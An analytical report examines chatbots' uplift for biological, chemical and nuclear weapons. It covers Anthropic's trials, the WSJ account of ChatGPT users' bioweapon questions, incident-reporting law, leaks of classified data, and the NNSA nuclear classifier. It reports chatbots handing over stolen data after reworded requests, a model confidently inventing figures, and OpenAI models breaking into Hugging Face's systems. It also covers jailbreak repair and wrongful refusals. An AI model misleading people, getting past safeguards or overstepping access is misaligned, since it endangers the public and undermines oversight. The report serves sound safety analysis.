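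Anthropic also asked five teams to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, a specialist in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic describes a comparison group only for its chemical weapons trial, in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. It reports significant uplift in that trial.

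The user's skill matters because Mythos 5 made mistakes that a beginner would probably build on, though a skilled user could catch some of them. The model stated invented figures as confidently as real ones, and testers could tell the two apart only by recalculating them. It also produced overoptimistic plans and sometimes continued with a request after pointing out a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, so even the expert graders don't know which would have worked.

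In later ratings, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the same position between the two thresholds, again with some uncertainty. It judged that the weaker Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was less sure how much the model might speed up the work of people with expertise.

A company has a reason to rate its own model as safe, because a high risk rating brings expensive safeguards and frustrated customers. But it may also want investors and customers to think that its model rivals the best scientists, which is a reason to rate the risk as high. It is therefore hard to say which way Anthropic's judgement might be biased.

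### Whether a leaked answer is harmless

Anthropic's ratings do not directly contradict developers' claims that particular leaked answers are harmless. Its testers used a powerful model without safeguards for many hours, often with expert help. The transcripts that reach the press contain far less and often come from older models. Eight weeks with the leading chatbots of 2025 did not clearly help beginners finish the core sequence, so a few replies from those models would have been very unlikely to enable a beginner to make a weapon. In an Indian case involving the poison ricin, it is unclear whether chatbots' answers helped the suspects at all. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk fairly small, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. He thinks this could change as models designed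 for biology improve.

The developers' defence is much weaker as a general rule. An answer that is useless to a student may save a virologist weeks, and the developer rarely knows which of them asked. Anthropic can't rely on the public-information argument for its best models while also saying that they offer more than people can usually find online. The laboratory results from 2025 give little reassurance about what someone could do with those models after getting past their safeguards.

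Even for beginners, the danger depends on how many people try. In the earlier calculation, chatbots led to about 21 extra successes among 1,000 people who attempted the core sequence. If only three people made a serious attempt, the same uplift would probably make no difference. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has more reason to worry about a small uplift than a single trial might suggest, but almost none of those users want to build a weapon.

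To find out how much chatbots help skilled people, researchers would have to compare how trained biologists perform in a laboratory with and without a current model. METR urges researchers to start piloting such trials now, but warns that teams of experts are harder to recruit than beginners and that success is harder to define when the experts are trying to create something new.

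## What records of real use show

Unlike trials with volunteers, developers' records can show who actually asks chatbots about weapons. A company can look up what a user asked, what the chatbot answered and what its staff did next. Outsiders rarely see these records. They learn about them when employees talk to journalists, police examine a suspect's chat history, or a company chooses to publish, as Anthropic did with its five cases involving scientists.

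### The Wall Street Journal investigation

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Many of the questions came after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025. Some were about how to produce the agents, and others were about how to release them. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities. In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) reads the Journal as strongly implying that these were real users and not a company exercise.

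The claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of users asked | Unnamed sources, including current and former employees of AI companies |
| Most of the questions were about poisons | OpenAI |
| A high-school biology student could follow some answers | OpenAI employees |
| Experts judged some answers "deadly accurate" | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
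| OpenAI banned the users without telling the authorities | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk at launch | A document OpenAI published |
| OpenAI lowered that rating in autumn 2025 | The Journal's reporting |

The claim about accuracy is second-hand. In the passage that Pearl quotes, the experts "reviewed the exchanges for ChatGPT", so OpenAI probably arranged the review and the newspaper heard the verdict from people who knew of it. It is also unclear whether "deadly accurate" describes answers about poisons, pathogens or both. A correct answer about a pathogen could contribute to far more deaths than one that helps somebody poison a relative.

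News outlets that summarised the investigation disagree about how many people got dangerous answers. Glavcom's Ukrainian article *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів* reports that ChatGPT gave instructions to hundreds of users. The Decoder reports that hundreds asked and some received step-by-step guides. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests. "Hundreds" is therefore best read as the number who asked, and far fewer may have got a usable answer.

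The outlets also differ on dates. Pearl places the questions in summer 2025, but a Romanian article, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, dates the conversations to early 2026. All these outlets summarised the same investigation, so the amount of coverage does not make its claims more certain. The same is true of the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), another entry in its incident monitor.

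Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. For example, 500 out of 500 million would be one in a million. But the count includes only the people OpenAI detected. If it detected half of those who asked such questions, the true number would be 1,000, and if it detected a tenth, 5,000. The people it missed may include the most careful ones, who are also the most worrying.

OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how often ChatGPT gives forbidden biology answers in real conversations. It has already done something similar for mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes early measurements, from live use, of how often the company's models respond badly to users in distress. OpenAI warns that these estimates have wide margins of error because bad responses are so rare. Dangerous biology answers are probably rarer still,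 so OpenAI would need to examine very many conversations.

Nobody knows what most of the users wanted. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that similar requests to other companies' chatbots may have come from people with malicious plans or from people testing the system. In OpenAI's records, a journalist testing ChatGPT or a novelist researching a plot would look much like an attacker. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* describes a more alarming conversation, in which a user got detailed information about ricin and then referred to an intention to kill his parents. That could have been a fantasy or a bad joke, but OpenAI could not find out by closing the account.

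### The dispute over GPT-5's risk rating

The Journal also reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn even though employees kept finding problematic answers.

OpenAI's published documents support the first claim but not the second. In its *GPT-5 System Card*, dated 7 August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" in biology and chemistry, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do so, and called the decision precautionary. On 12 November, it wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk", with the same kind of safeguards.

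The Journal's report could still be right if OpenAI lowered its internal estimate of GPT-5's abilities but kept the stricter safeguards as a precaution, or if it changed the rating later in the autumn. The unnamed sources may instead have been mistaken. Either way, the November document makes it unlikely that OpenAI had dropped its extra biology safeguards across ChatGPT by then.

OpenAI's High rating in August applied only to the slower reasoning model, while a faster model answered most questions in ChatGPT. OpenAI used jailbreaks to test both models on requests about non-violent crime. The reasoning model avoided a forbidden answer 99.5% of the time and the fast one 93.4%, so the fast model failed about 13 times as often (6.6 ÷ 0.5). These tests did not measure biology separately. The users in the Journal's investigation could have reached either model, so the High rating alone does not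 establish which safeguards they encountered.

### Pressure to refuse less often

According to the Journal's investigation, as reported by The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models should not say "no" too often because health researchers needed answers. Whether this was sensible depends on the exact wording, since an instruction to stop blocking vaccine research would be sensible but one to answer more questions about weapons would not.

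OpenAI had publicly described a related change in the *GPT-5 System Card*. It trained its earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request looked acceptable. The company says this works poorly for dual-use questions, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may help an attacker. It therefore trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe-completions, which is based on the safety of the answer rather than a guess about the user's intent.

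OpenAI found that this method made GPT-5's reasoning model more helpful than its predecessor, o3, and safer, particularly on dual-use questions. Its failures were also less severe. If these results hold outside OpenAI's own tests, a model can refuse less often and still be safer. But the method requires the model to judge how much detail is too much, and a misjudgment may give an attacker part of a procedure, while a mistaken refusal gives them nothing.

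The executives' instruction alone is therefore weak evidence of recklessness. It would be much more damaging if the executives had seen specific dangerous answers from employees and chosen to leave the model unchanged. OpenAI's internal records could show whether that happened, but the published accounts don't.

Records of real use reveal dangerous answers better than wrongful refusals, because an alarming answer may lead to an investigation while a wrongful refusal looks like a safeguard that worked. If a chatbot refuses a public health researcher's question about an unfamiliar virus during an outbreak, she may lose an afternoon and turn to another source without complaining. Managers who looked only at misuse would then underestimate how much stricter filters hinder legitimate users.

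### What criminal cases add

A police investigation can reveal more about a user's intent than a chat transcript does. In 2025, Indian authorities arrested a doctor accused of planning to attack crowded areas in major cities with a toxin made from beans. Officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, according to an Indian Express report cited by Inc.

This case is better evidence that a suspected attacker used ChatGPT than that ChatGPT helped him. To show that it helped, investigators would need to compare his questions and the chatbot's answers with what he already knew and what he did afterwards. A doctor might already have learned about the toxin from a textbook. Even if ChatGPT refused to answer his questions, his chat history could be evidence of what he intended. The plot also remains an allegation, because he has been arrested but not convicted.

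Other attackers have reportedly used chatbots for more ordinary help. Pearl cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles and used the modified motorcycles in an attack. He argues that a good book would probably have helped them just as much. The case shows that violent groups consult chatbots and act on the advice, but it is weak evidence about biological weapons, where following the advice is much harder.

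### When a developer tells the police

OpenAI decides for itself when to report a user. It told the Journal that it contacts law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK. Glavcom reports that OpenAI scans conversations, passes particularly worrying threats against other people to its staff, and may then notify the police.

This test suits a threatened shooting better than a biological weapon. A credible threat to attack a school tomorrow is an imminent risk, but somebody slowly learning to produce a pathogen may be months from being able to harm anyone. OpenAI expects such a project to take weeks or months of sustained questions. If the company waits until the risk is imminent, it may find out about the danger too late or not at all, because the user could stop using ChatGPT once he has the information he needs and may never write a threat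 for the staff to review.

OpenAI's response to the ricin conversation is harder to defend. If the published report is accurate, the user asked for a deadly poison and said he intended to kill particular people. The report leaves out his exact words and anything else OpenAI knew about him, either of which could have made the threat less credible. Even so, OpenAI could only close his account, while the police could have checked whether his parents were in danger.

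Reporting everybody who asks about weapons would expose many innocent people to police investigation. Suppose OpenAI finds 500 such users and five of them are dangerous. If it reports all 500, police will investigate 99 innocent people for each dangerous one. If its staff first review the conversations, correctly identify four of the five, and wrongly flag 5% of the other 495, police will get about 29 reports, which is a manageable number, and roughly one in seven will concern a dangerous person. However, about 25 innocent people would still face an investigation, and the review would miss one dangerous user.

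The consequences of reporting a user also depend on where the user lives. The users in the Journal's investigation came from around the world, and some governments might imprison somebody for a legal, harmless question. Users who fear being reported could move to a downloaded model that no company monitors. Banning an account also sends a determined person elsewhere, where nobody is monitoring them. OpenAI therefore has good reason to have staff review these cases, and to drop the requirement that harm be imminent when a user has named a target or is making real progress towards a weapon.

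### What the law requires

US law does not generally require AI companies to report people who ask about weapons. The laws and bills on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell the government about harm their systems have caused or dangerous abilities they have found in them.

California passed the first such law in the United States for the most powerful models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. In Congress, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would cover dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to CybersecAsia.

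| Measure | Status | What the developer reports | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act | Duty in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
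| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 | Dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological threats | Seven days, to the authorities; 48 hours for the most serious cases, to congressional leaders |

The conversations in the Journal's investigation would probably not trigger the California or EU duties, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The congressional bill might apply, since a model that gives accurate instructions for a biological weapon arguably has a dangerous capability. If regulators interpreted that phrase to include every partly correct answer, companies could overwhelm the government with reports about textbook biology.

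Another limit of California's law became apparent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. KQED reports that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state, because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running. Developers discover many dangerous abilities during their own tests, so this exclusion could keep some of the most useful warnings from the state. Reports that developers do submit under the law aren't automatically public.

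None of these measures imposes a general duty to report suspicious users. Reporting a user means asking the police to check whether that person is dangerous, whereas reporting a flaw means telling the developer or a regulator that a product gives dangerous answers. A company may need to do both after the same conversation, since repairing the product won't protect the user's intended victim and the flaw will remain if the company only bans the user.

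The two kinds of report also need different evidence. An engineer can investigate a flaw using the question and answer with the user's name removed, but the police need to know who the user is. A developer could therefore report many more dangerous answers to a regulator than to the police without exposing innocent people to investigation.

OpenAI's records could also help it find flaws that outside experts miss. The Journal reported that OpenAI's own staff found many of the bad answers, which partly contradicts Esvelt's argument that companies can't fix problems unless experts warn them. But somebody still had to ask specialists whether those answers were accurate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business, but that does not establish whether OpenAI fixed the particular answers its staff had found.

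Some proposals would stop a would-be attacker without relying on the developer to identify him. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders for sequences that could be used to create harmful pathogens. These checks would work whichever chatbot the customer had used, including a downloaded one. But they would not stop someone from making poison from a plant, and most of the users in the Journal's investigation had asked about poisons.

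## Whether chatbots can reveal classified information

The dangerous biology in most published transcripts was already public. Revealing a government secret would be a different kind of failure. A chatbot could do this by repeating leaked text from its training data, finding leaked files through a web search, or working out the secret from public facts.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a chatbot disclosing classified information that was still secret at the time. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the people who could confirm such a case generally aren't allowed to. In a narrow legal sense, chatbots have probably disclosed classified information many times. WikiLeaks published about 250,000 US diplomatic cables in 2010 and 2011, and the classified ones remained classified after publication. A chatbot that summarises one of them is repeating classified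 information that has been public for years.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* includes a milder account that an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press. The official said that Mythos had found weaknesses within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this didn't mean it could have exploited them in that time. In both accounts, the model was testing computer security for the government, and no user of a public chatbot learned a secret from it.

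### Repeating leaked text

A model may learn text that the text's owner never meant to publish, if a copy was on the web when the developer collected the training data. It can memorise some passages closely enough to repeat them, especially passages that appear many times in the data. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed this risk before ChatGPT existed, warning that a model might give sensitive information to people who had no access to the original or no means of searching for it.

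The closest evidence comes from copyright research. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's models could tell the original wording of 13,962 paragraphs from paraphrases. The paragraphs came from 34 technical books, with some parts free to read and others behind a paywall. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the paywalled text and 0.64 on the free text.

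This suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text that was not freely available, but the evidence is weak because the 95% intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.60 to 0.96 for the paywalled text and from 0.36 to 0.93 for the free text. Recognising a paragraph is also much easier than reciting it. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff, showed little or no recognition of either kind of text, so a model may retain little of a secret document even if it was trained on it.

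Secrets could also reach a developer through its users. In summer 2025 the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uploaded government files to ChatGPT, according to Meduza (2026), a Russian-language outlet summarising a Politico report. The files were marked for official use only, and none was classified. For another user to see such a file, OpenAI would have to train a model on the conversation, the model would have to memorise text that probably appeared only once in its training data, and the other user would have to prompt the model to reproduce it. Nobody has reported that this happened.

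### Finding leaked files by searching

A chatbot with web search can find a leaked file the day after hackers post it, without having memorised any of it. The best evidence that chatbots do this comes from Israel.

*Shall I Show You Photos, Too?* (Czerny, 2025), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, tested whether chatbots would hand over data stolen by hackers with links to Iran. Israel had tried to contain these leaks with gag orders, blocked websites and requests to social media companies. ChatGPT refused the most direct requests, but after slight changes in wording it supplied stolen photographs, internal ministry documents and links to complete sets of files, along with a password for opening them. It also offered to look for leaked material that the user hadn't asked about.

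Grok described emails taken from senior Israeli officers, and it linked to documents from companies believed to work with the defence establishment. Perplexity, a search chatbot, also linked to some leaks. Claude was the hardest to persuade. However, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign interference found that all six chatbots it named, including Claude, gave details of one such leak and links to the images.

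Much of this sensitive material was personal, such as identity numbers, medical histories and police files, but Czerny doesn't describe any of it as classified. The investigation still shows that the search route works, since a search tool would find a classified file on the same website just as easily.

The hackers had already published the data, so a foreign intelligence service could have collected it without a chatbot. The chatbots mainly helped people who didn't know that the leak existed, where to find the data or how to open it. A jealous former partner or a petty fraudster is more likely to need that help than a spy. If a classified file leaked, a chatbot would probably add the most damage in the first hours, before hostile governments had found the file themselves.

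### Working out a secret from public facts

The 2021 paper on language models also predicted that they might one day infer a military strategy or a business secret by combining scattered data, without any leak. As an example, it gave an invented exchange in which a model deduces classified information about NASA's security from a mass of documents.

In the US, information is ordinarily open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies this label to data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, about producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and about using that material to produce energy. The label doesn't cover data the government has declassified. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the data need not belong to the government or come from government research.

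Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it is classified from the moment somebody creates it, even if a student works it out alone. Anyone who passes it on commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

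A chatbot could therefore produce Restricted Data by reasoning correctly, without access to any classified document. Biology has no equivalent rule. If a chatbot worked out a new way to produce a pathogen, the answer could be far more dangerous than an old detail of reactor design and still not be classified.

People have worked out nuclear secrets before. In 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from open sources. A few physicists with recent doctorates and no access to weapons secrets produced a design on paper in less than three years, and the laboratory judged it credible. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson.

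The most important legal precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it presented concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article.

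Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would treat a chatbot's bomb instructions as Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled them from public sources. The precedent is weaker than that suggests, because it is a preliminary order from one trial judge that doesn't bind other courts, and no appeal court ruled on the dispute. A developer would also argue that it didn't know what its model would write. Zhang and Henderson reply that companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models, which could count as a reason to believe that harm would follow. If this argument is right, the law gives companies an incentive to say less about the dangers they foresee.

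The law could affect open-weight models more severely. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can extract nuclear secrets from a downloaded model, the model's weights (its internal numbers) might themselves be secret from the moment training put the information there. A company that runs its own model can at least filter the answers.

These precedents show that skilled people can infer secrets from public sources, but they are weaker evidence that chatbots can. The Livermore physicists had years to check their work, and Morland could ask scientists follow-up questions. A chatbot might combine the same facts faster but get an essential one wrong, and only someone who already knew the secret could detect the error.

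### Testing Claude with nuclear officials

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, employs people who know which nuclear information is classified. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in such a setting before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

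Anthropic didn't disclose what NNSA found, so the public can't tell whether Claude revealed a secret, came close to revealing one or gave confident but wrong answers. Anthropic and NNSA later built a safeguard, which suggests that they took the risk seriously, but they could have built it as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. NNSA's experts listed warning signs that distinguish weapons development from energy, medicine and policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked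 the labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. Using artificial prompts let NNSA protect its secrets and Anthropic keep its users' conversations private.

| Result on the artificial prompts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts the classifier caught | 94.8% |
| Harmful prompts it labelled benign | 5.2% |
| Benign prompts it labelled harmful | 0% |
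| All labels that were correct | 96.2% |

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if a share h of the prompts was harmful:

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, which for 300 prompts would be roughly 220 harmful and 80 benign. Zero false alarms on 80 benign prompts is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, by the same calculation as for GPT-5's 20 refusals. Most real prompts are benign, so at that rate most alarms would be false, as in the earlier example of a biology filter.

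The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic says that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is a fairer test than one using prompts written to test the classifier, but the red-teamers' requests were deliberately alarming, and a careful spy would try to ask questions that a student might ask.

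At launch the classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic, a share that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes as limited. A tool that detects 94.8% of the harmful conversations it monitors, but monitors only one conversation in ten, would detect fewer than one in ten harmful conversations overall. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a company spokesperson said those developers could easily adopt it.

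In February 2026 the Trump administration disrupted the partnership by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the following week that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

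The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually applies to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in Northern California ruled against the designation that August. Four weeks later, Anthropic lost its legal fight to shed the label, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

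Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the nuclear testing continued. Intelligence agencies tested Mythos months after the order, so it did not end all secret work between the government and the company. But a classifier based on warning signs from 2024 and 2025 may need updating for more capable models, and Anthropic can't do that properly without NNSA's experts.

### Whether a model without secrets can reveal any

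Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the classifier is largely for show. She commented on Anthropic's project in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article (Gault, 2025). According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

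This is a strong objection to the idea that Claude might recite secrets. NNSA had good reason not to give Anthropic any secrets, and models tend to be weaker on subjects with little public text. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), a study of ChatGPT as an assistant for nuclear energy research, the researchers expected ChatGPT to give poorer answers about export-controlled software than about a free equivalent. They didn't test this, because they deliberately avoided asking about the controlled software.

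The objection is weaker against the claim that chatbots could infer secrets. Morland and the Livermore physicists had no secret documents either, and the law treats a correct deduction as Restricted Data whatever its source. For the objection to hold, Khlaaf would have to show that models can't make such deductions reliably. That may have been true of the models NNSA tested in 2024, but it is less certain for a model as capable as Mythos 5. NNSA could provide better evidence by disclosing whether Claude ever got a secret right, but that answer might itself be classified.

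The classifier could also be useful even if it protects no secrets. It screens for people who seem to be developing a weapon, and such a person might ask only about published physics. It is less clear whether Anthropic should describe this as keeping Claude from building a bomb, because a country or group with a perfect design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

For this reason, nuclear specialists have traditionally focused on nuclear material. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines nuclear safeguards as measures to deter the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Zhang and Henderson take the threat from AI more seriously than Khlaaf does, but they also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a chatbot to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments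 should perhaps focus on the later steps.

### Why outsiders can't verify a leak

A user who gets an answer that looks like a secret about a nuclear weapon can't check it against the real information, which she isn't allowed to see. An official who knows the secret generally can't confirm or deny the answer, since either response would help someone trying to learn it.

The bakery with the secret cake has the same problem. If its chatbot gives ten customers ten different recipes and the owner complains about only one, she reveals which one is real. She has to stay silent about all ten, including the nine that are wrong. A government that stays silent about a supposed leak may therefore be hiding an embarrassing disclosure or ignoring something the chatbot made up.

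Chatbots are good at producing such fantasies. A model that has read thousands of declassified documents can imitate their headings, code names and dry style, and add invented figures. Mythos 5's testers could catch its invented figures by recalculating them, but an outsider may lack the data to check a classified figure this way.

If a chatbot gives an answer that seems classified and the same wording is on a public website, the chatbot probably found or memorised it there. If the answer changes each time someone asks in a new conversation, the chatbot is probably inventing it. But a consistent answer may only mean that the model has learned a popular mistake or a detail from a novel.

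Even a good check leaves a lot of doubt when real leaks are rare. Suppose that ten of 10,000 secret-looking answers contain a real secret, and that nine of those ten stay the same when the question is repeated, as do 5% of the invented answers. About 500 invented answers would then pass the check along with the nine real secrets, so an answer that passed would have less than a 2% chance of being real. These numbers are hypothetical, but a journalist with one alarming transcript should expect similar odds.

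The developer may not be able to judge the answer either. Unless its staff have the right clearance, NNSA can't tell them which sentence is classified, so they can check only whether a new version of the chatbot refuses the original question. The new version might still reveal the same fact in reply to a different question, and the staff wouldn't recognise it.

A very precise filter could also reveal classified information. If the chatbot answered questions about nine possible designs but refused to discuss the tenth, the refusal would indicate which design was classified. The developer therefore has to block a wider area that includes plenty of harmless information, so the chatbot refuses more harmless questions from nuclear engineers and historians.

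NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic partly solves this problem. Officials with clearance can question a model inside a secure facility, compare its answers with classified information, and send the developer only a list of warning signs or a verdict on each test prompt. The developer can then improve its filter without learning the secrets it protects. But this works only while the agency and the company cooperate, and the public has to trust both about the result.

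## How developers repair a reported failure

A developer that receives a report of a dangerous biology answer can read the answer and ask experts about it, which is often impossible with a suspected nuclear secret. Its engineers can't simply delete the fault from the model, so they have to change what the model has learned or the filters around it, then check that the change works without blocking too many harmless questions.

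### From report to retest

If a virologist tells a developer that its chatbot explained how to produce a pathogen, the report first has to reach someone who can recognise the danger. A customer service agent might file it as a routine complaint.

Staff then try to reproduce the answer. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so staff can't conclude much from one refusal. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer one time in ten, staff need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). They also need to know the whole conversation, the exact model and the type of account, which is why Anthropic asked GAO for more detail about its tests.

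If the answer reappears, the developer judges how serious the failure is by how many dangerous questions the method works on, how much harm the answers could do, and how easily other people could use the method. A jailbreak can also make the answers less detailed. Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. On seven of the eight, the answers that got through contained fewer of the expected details than those of an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is largely because participants moved on once an answer was good enough to pass, so a more patient attacker might get more detailed answers.

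The developer may then apply a stopgap while it works on a lasting repair. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a flaw requiring a new kind of defence could take weeks or months. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well and how widely it works, what the repair requires, and how much the repair would inconvenience legitimate users. A company may therefore choose to leave a minor flaw open because fixing it would hinder customers more than the flaw helps an attacker.

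Finally, somebody has to test the repair. Testers should repeat the original request and try other wordings and older versions of the chatbot, which may still produce the answer. They should also ask harmless questions on the same subject to find out what else the repair blocks.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government do much of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. A developer working alone may fix its own chatbot without learning that the same method works on a rival's.

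A successful retest can also go out of date. By January 2026, attackers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. The next month, the British government's AI Security Institute developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal one for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

### Choosing a repair

Developers can choose one of several repairs or combine them. Anthropic's experience supports the times below for classifiers and withdrawal; the other times are rough estimates.

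| Repair | Speed | What it covers | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase or pattern | Hours or days | The reported wording and close copies | Usually small |
| Retrain a classifier | Days for an adjustment, weeks for a rewrite | A subject or a technique | More false blocks if the filter becomes broader |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Potentially many wordings, wherever people use the new model | Possibly more refusals of harmless questions |
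| Reroute requests to a weaker model | At once, if the system already exists | Whatever the classifier flags | Weaker answers |
| Withdraw the product | The same day | Everything the product does | Nobody can use it |

Developers can block a pattern quickly, but users can easily get around the block. For example, if a customer tricks a bakery's chatbot into revealing a secret cake recipe, the owner can block the customer's exact sentence the same afternoon, but the next customer may still get the recipe by asking in French.

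Retraining a classifier can cover more wordings because the classifier learns from examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. A classifier is also much smaller than the main model, so the developer can retrain it without changing anything else the chatbot does.

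When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. After retraining the classifier, they checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, according to Anthropic. This check is as necessary when loosening a filter as when tightening one, because a small change in the rules could let through something dangerous.

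Retraining the model is slower, but it can work even when people use the model without the developer's filters. This matters most for open-weight models, although retraining can't repair copies people already have, including copies of the two models in NBC's test.

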